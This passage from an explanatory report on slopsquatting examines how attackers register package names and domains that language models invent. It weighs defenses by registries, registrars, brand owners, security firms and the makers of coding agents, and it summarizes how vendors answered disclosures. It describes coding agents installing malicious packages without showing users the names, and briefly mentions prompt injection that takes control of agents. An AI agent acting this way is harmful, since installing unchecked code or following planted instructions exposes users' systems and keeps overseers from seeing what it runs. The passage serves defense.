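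An older thread, *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, argues that placeholder packages leave room to explain the problem and need an administrator only when there is a dispute. But users have to trust whoever owns the placeholder. SquatGuard's description mentions an attempt to "clean up the agent environment", which means running the volunteers' code on somebody else's computer. A prohibited name doesn't require users to trust anyone new, so asking the registry to prohibit the name seems better where it is willing to act.

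### What would it cost to buy the domains?

A company can't ask a single registry to prohibit every domain that resembles its brand, but it can buy some of them. Unit 42 put about 250,000 invented domains on its watchlist. If they were all .com names, registering them would cost about $2.74 million a year at the wholesale price of $10.97 each, before any registrar markup. If the list contains only 87,630 domains, as some of Unit 42's other figures imply, the cost falls to about $961,000.

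No single buyer would have to pay all of this. The larger list covers 913 brands, so the average brand would need 274 domains at about $3,000 a year, which a large bank could easily afford. But the list has no natural end, because more questions, models and domain endings would produce more names. The owner must also pay for each name every year or lose it, and attackers can switch to a name that nobody bought. Unit 42 described four domains that attackers registered and used after its models had produced them. Buying the full list for a year to block those four would have cost almost $700,000 for each one.

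A ranked list is therefore more practical. Ten domains for each of the 913 brands would cost about $100,000 a year, or $110 per brand, but choosing them is hard. A company could pick the names that models repeat most often, since its customers are most likely to see those. Each purchase would then be more useful, but the most repeated names may not be the ones attackers want. Among Churilov's packages, people were no more likely to register the names that all five models had invented than the others.

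Registrars, the companies that sell domains, could stop an attacker earlier because they see each order before a website exists. A registrar could hold any order that matches a forecast until it has verified the buyer, but the attacker could switch to another of the more than two thousand registrars. The registry that runs .com could check the .com names from all of them. Some European registries already screen new names for signs of abuse, but no registry or registrar appears to check them against names that models invent.

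Security companies can act on a forecast without buying anything. For example, Unit 42's parent company can block forecast domains in its web filter before anyone registers them. This protects its customers at little extra cost, but everyone else depends on what the company chooses to share.

### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

The common advice to check whether a package exists before installing it does little to stop slopsquatting. The install command already fails when nobody has registered the name, and once an attacker has registered it, the check succeeds and the developer installs the malware. The check is still useful for keeping nonexistent names out of a project's files, where they could remain for months until somebody registers them, as react-codeshift did.

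A name can also belong to a real package that does something else. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package that does this is tabula-py, while tabula formats plain-text tables and was last updated in November 2012. It isn't malicious, but an agent that checked only that the package existed would install the wrong one.

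Other checks examine the package itself. *package-guard-mcp*, a free tool described on Socket's site, lets a coding agent check whether a package exists, whether OSV lists a security problem with it, how old it is and how often people download it. An attacker can get past each of these checks. OSV lists malware only after somebody has found it, and an attacker can wait for a package to age. Download counts can mislead, since Lanyado's test package had at least 15,000 downloads within about three months although nobody had any reason to want it.

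The blog post *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) recommends that agents wait 24 to 72 hours before installing any new version of a package, because registries remove most malicious packages within days. The delay has little downside, and it would help against an attack that others notice quickly, such as the npm flood in August. It would help less against the PhantomRaven packages, since one of them was still getting downloads about six months after the campaign began.

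The post also suggests turning off install scripts, which are programs that run automatically during installation. Neither npm nor pip, Python's installer, turns them off by default. But *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the malicious packages in the August flood didn't need install scripts, because they infected the computer as soon as a project imported them. An agent should therefore also run new code in an isolated environment that contains no passwords or keys, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

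The strongest protection against invented names is a list of approved packages, because an attacker's new package won't be on it, whether or not anyone forecast the name. But somebody has to review every package a developer wants to add, which is easier for a large company than for a person working alone.

A cheaper option is for a company to refuse any package whose name was on a forecast before the package existed. An attacker can't get past this check by registering the name. Applied to Churilov's list, the check would have blocked all 25 packages that people later registered, including the one known to be malware. It would also have blocked any legitimate ones until someone at the company approved them. The check can't catch names missing from the list, so companies would still need the other protections.

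Companies that run coding agents could make the list themselves by logging each attempt to install a package that doesn't exist, as a registry can. *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents* recommends this logging as an early warning.

### Whose problem is it?

Before publishing, Spira and colleagues reported their findings to 11 companies and projects, ten of which replied. Seven said that the problem was not a vulnerability in their product or was outside the program that had received the report:

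- GitHub said that people are supposed to be able to create repositories under any available name, and that the risk comes from models and agents that trust what they find.
- Cursor said that its program excludes cases in which the AI follows untrusted instructions.
- OpenAI and Anthropic said that their programs don't cover the content of a model's answers. Anthropic gave another address for research on model behavior, which had not replied by the time of the paper.
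- xAI also gave another address, which sent a general acknowledgment.
- OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, said that users who install an add-on have chosen to trust it. NanoClaw, a related assistant, said that its design already confines the damage.

The other three were more open to changes. Google passed the report to the product team, and Cline, another coding assistant, said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub, which distributes add-ons for OpenClaw, said it was considering reserving risky names, checking new names that closely resemble existing ones, and making assistants search before they install.

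The seven may still act despite these replies. A bug bounty program decides which reports earn a reward, and a company may fix a problem it won't pay for. The reports also covered hidden instructions that took control of agents, so some of the replies were mainly about prompt injection. But a researcher who wanted to report only invented names would have had trouble finding out where to send them.

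The people who run PyPI put much of the responsibility on users. After the spam campaign, PyPI wrote that users should always verify the names of the projects they install. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, gave similar advice in The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025). But Larson also said nobody can measure how many installations result from hallucinations unless model providers share more information. One person who replied to the SquatGuard volunteers said more bluntly that invented names were the responsibility of "vibe coders", people who let a model write their software. The volunteers answered that large companies are spending millions of dollars to persuade people with little technical skill to work this way, and that such people need protection.

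Users can't easily solve this on their own. An agent may install a package without showing anyone its name, and the most obvious check, whether the package exists, fails once an attacker has registered the name. The developer's model makes the original mistake, but a registry can block a known name for the users of every model with one blocklist entry. The company that makes the agent has to handle names that nobody has forecast, because those must be checked when the agent installs the package. GitHub is right that it didn't cause the error, but that doesn't settle whether it should help prevent the harm.

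Names that several models invent are especially hard to report, because no single developer can fix them. Churilov plans to send each developer the results for its own model, and Spira and colleagues also contacted each company separately. Neither paper mentions a way to report a flaw to all the affected developers at once. OSV doesn't provide one, because it lists packages that somebody has already published.

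The registries could serve as the shared channel for package names, since users of all the models install from them. npm would have to accept reports from researchers, and both registries would have to say which names they had blocked. Insecure code has no shared channel because it doesn't pass through any one organization between the model and a website, so a researcher who finds the same flaw in code written by six models has to write to six developers.

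| Who | What they can see | What they can do | What they have done | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of models and agents | Their users' questions, the model's answers and failed installations | Require a search; train against invented names | Some agents search, but not every time | Slower answers; retraining, which may weaken coding |
| Package registries | Every new package and failed request | Prohibit names or inspect packages that use them | PyPI checked Churilov's names; npm had no suitable channel for them | Staff time; legitimate projects may lose names |
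| Brand owners | Domains that resemble their own | Buy the likeliest ones | Many buy lookalike domains, but no known purchases followed a model's forecast | $10.97 a year for each .com name, wholesale |
| Domain registries and registrars | Each name as somebody registers it | Delay or refuse suspicious orders | Some registries screen names, but apparently not against forecasts | Delays and lost sales |
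| Security companies | New registrations and their customers' traffic | Block names and warn others | Unit 42 keeps a watchlist; Socket reviewed 18 npm names | Research and monitoring, which customers pay for |
| People and companies that install packages | The names they are about to install, unless an agent hides them | Approve packages in advance, wait, or isolate new code | Nobody has measured how many do this | Time spent on reviews; slower updates |
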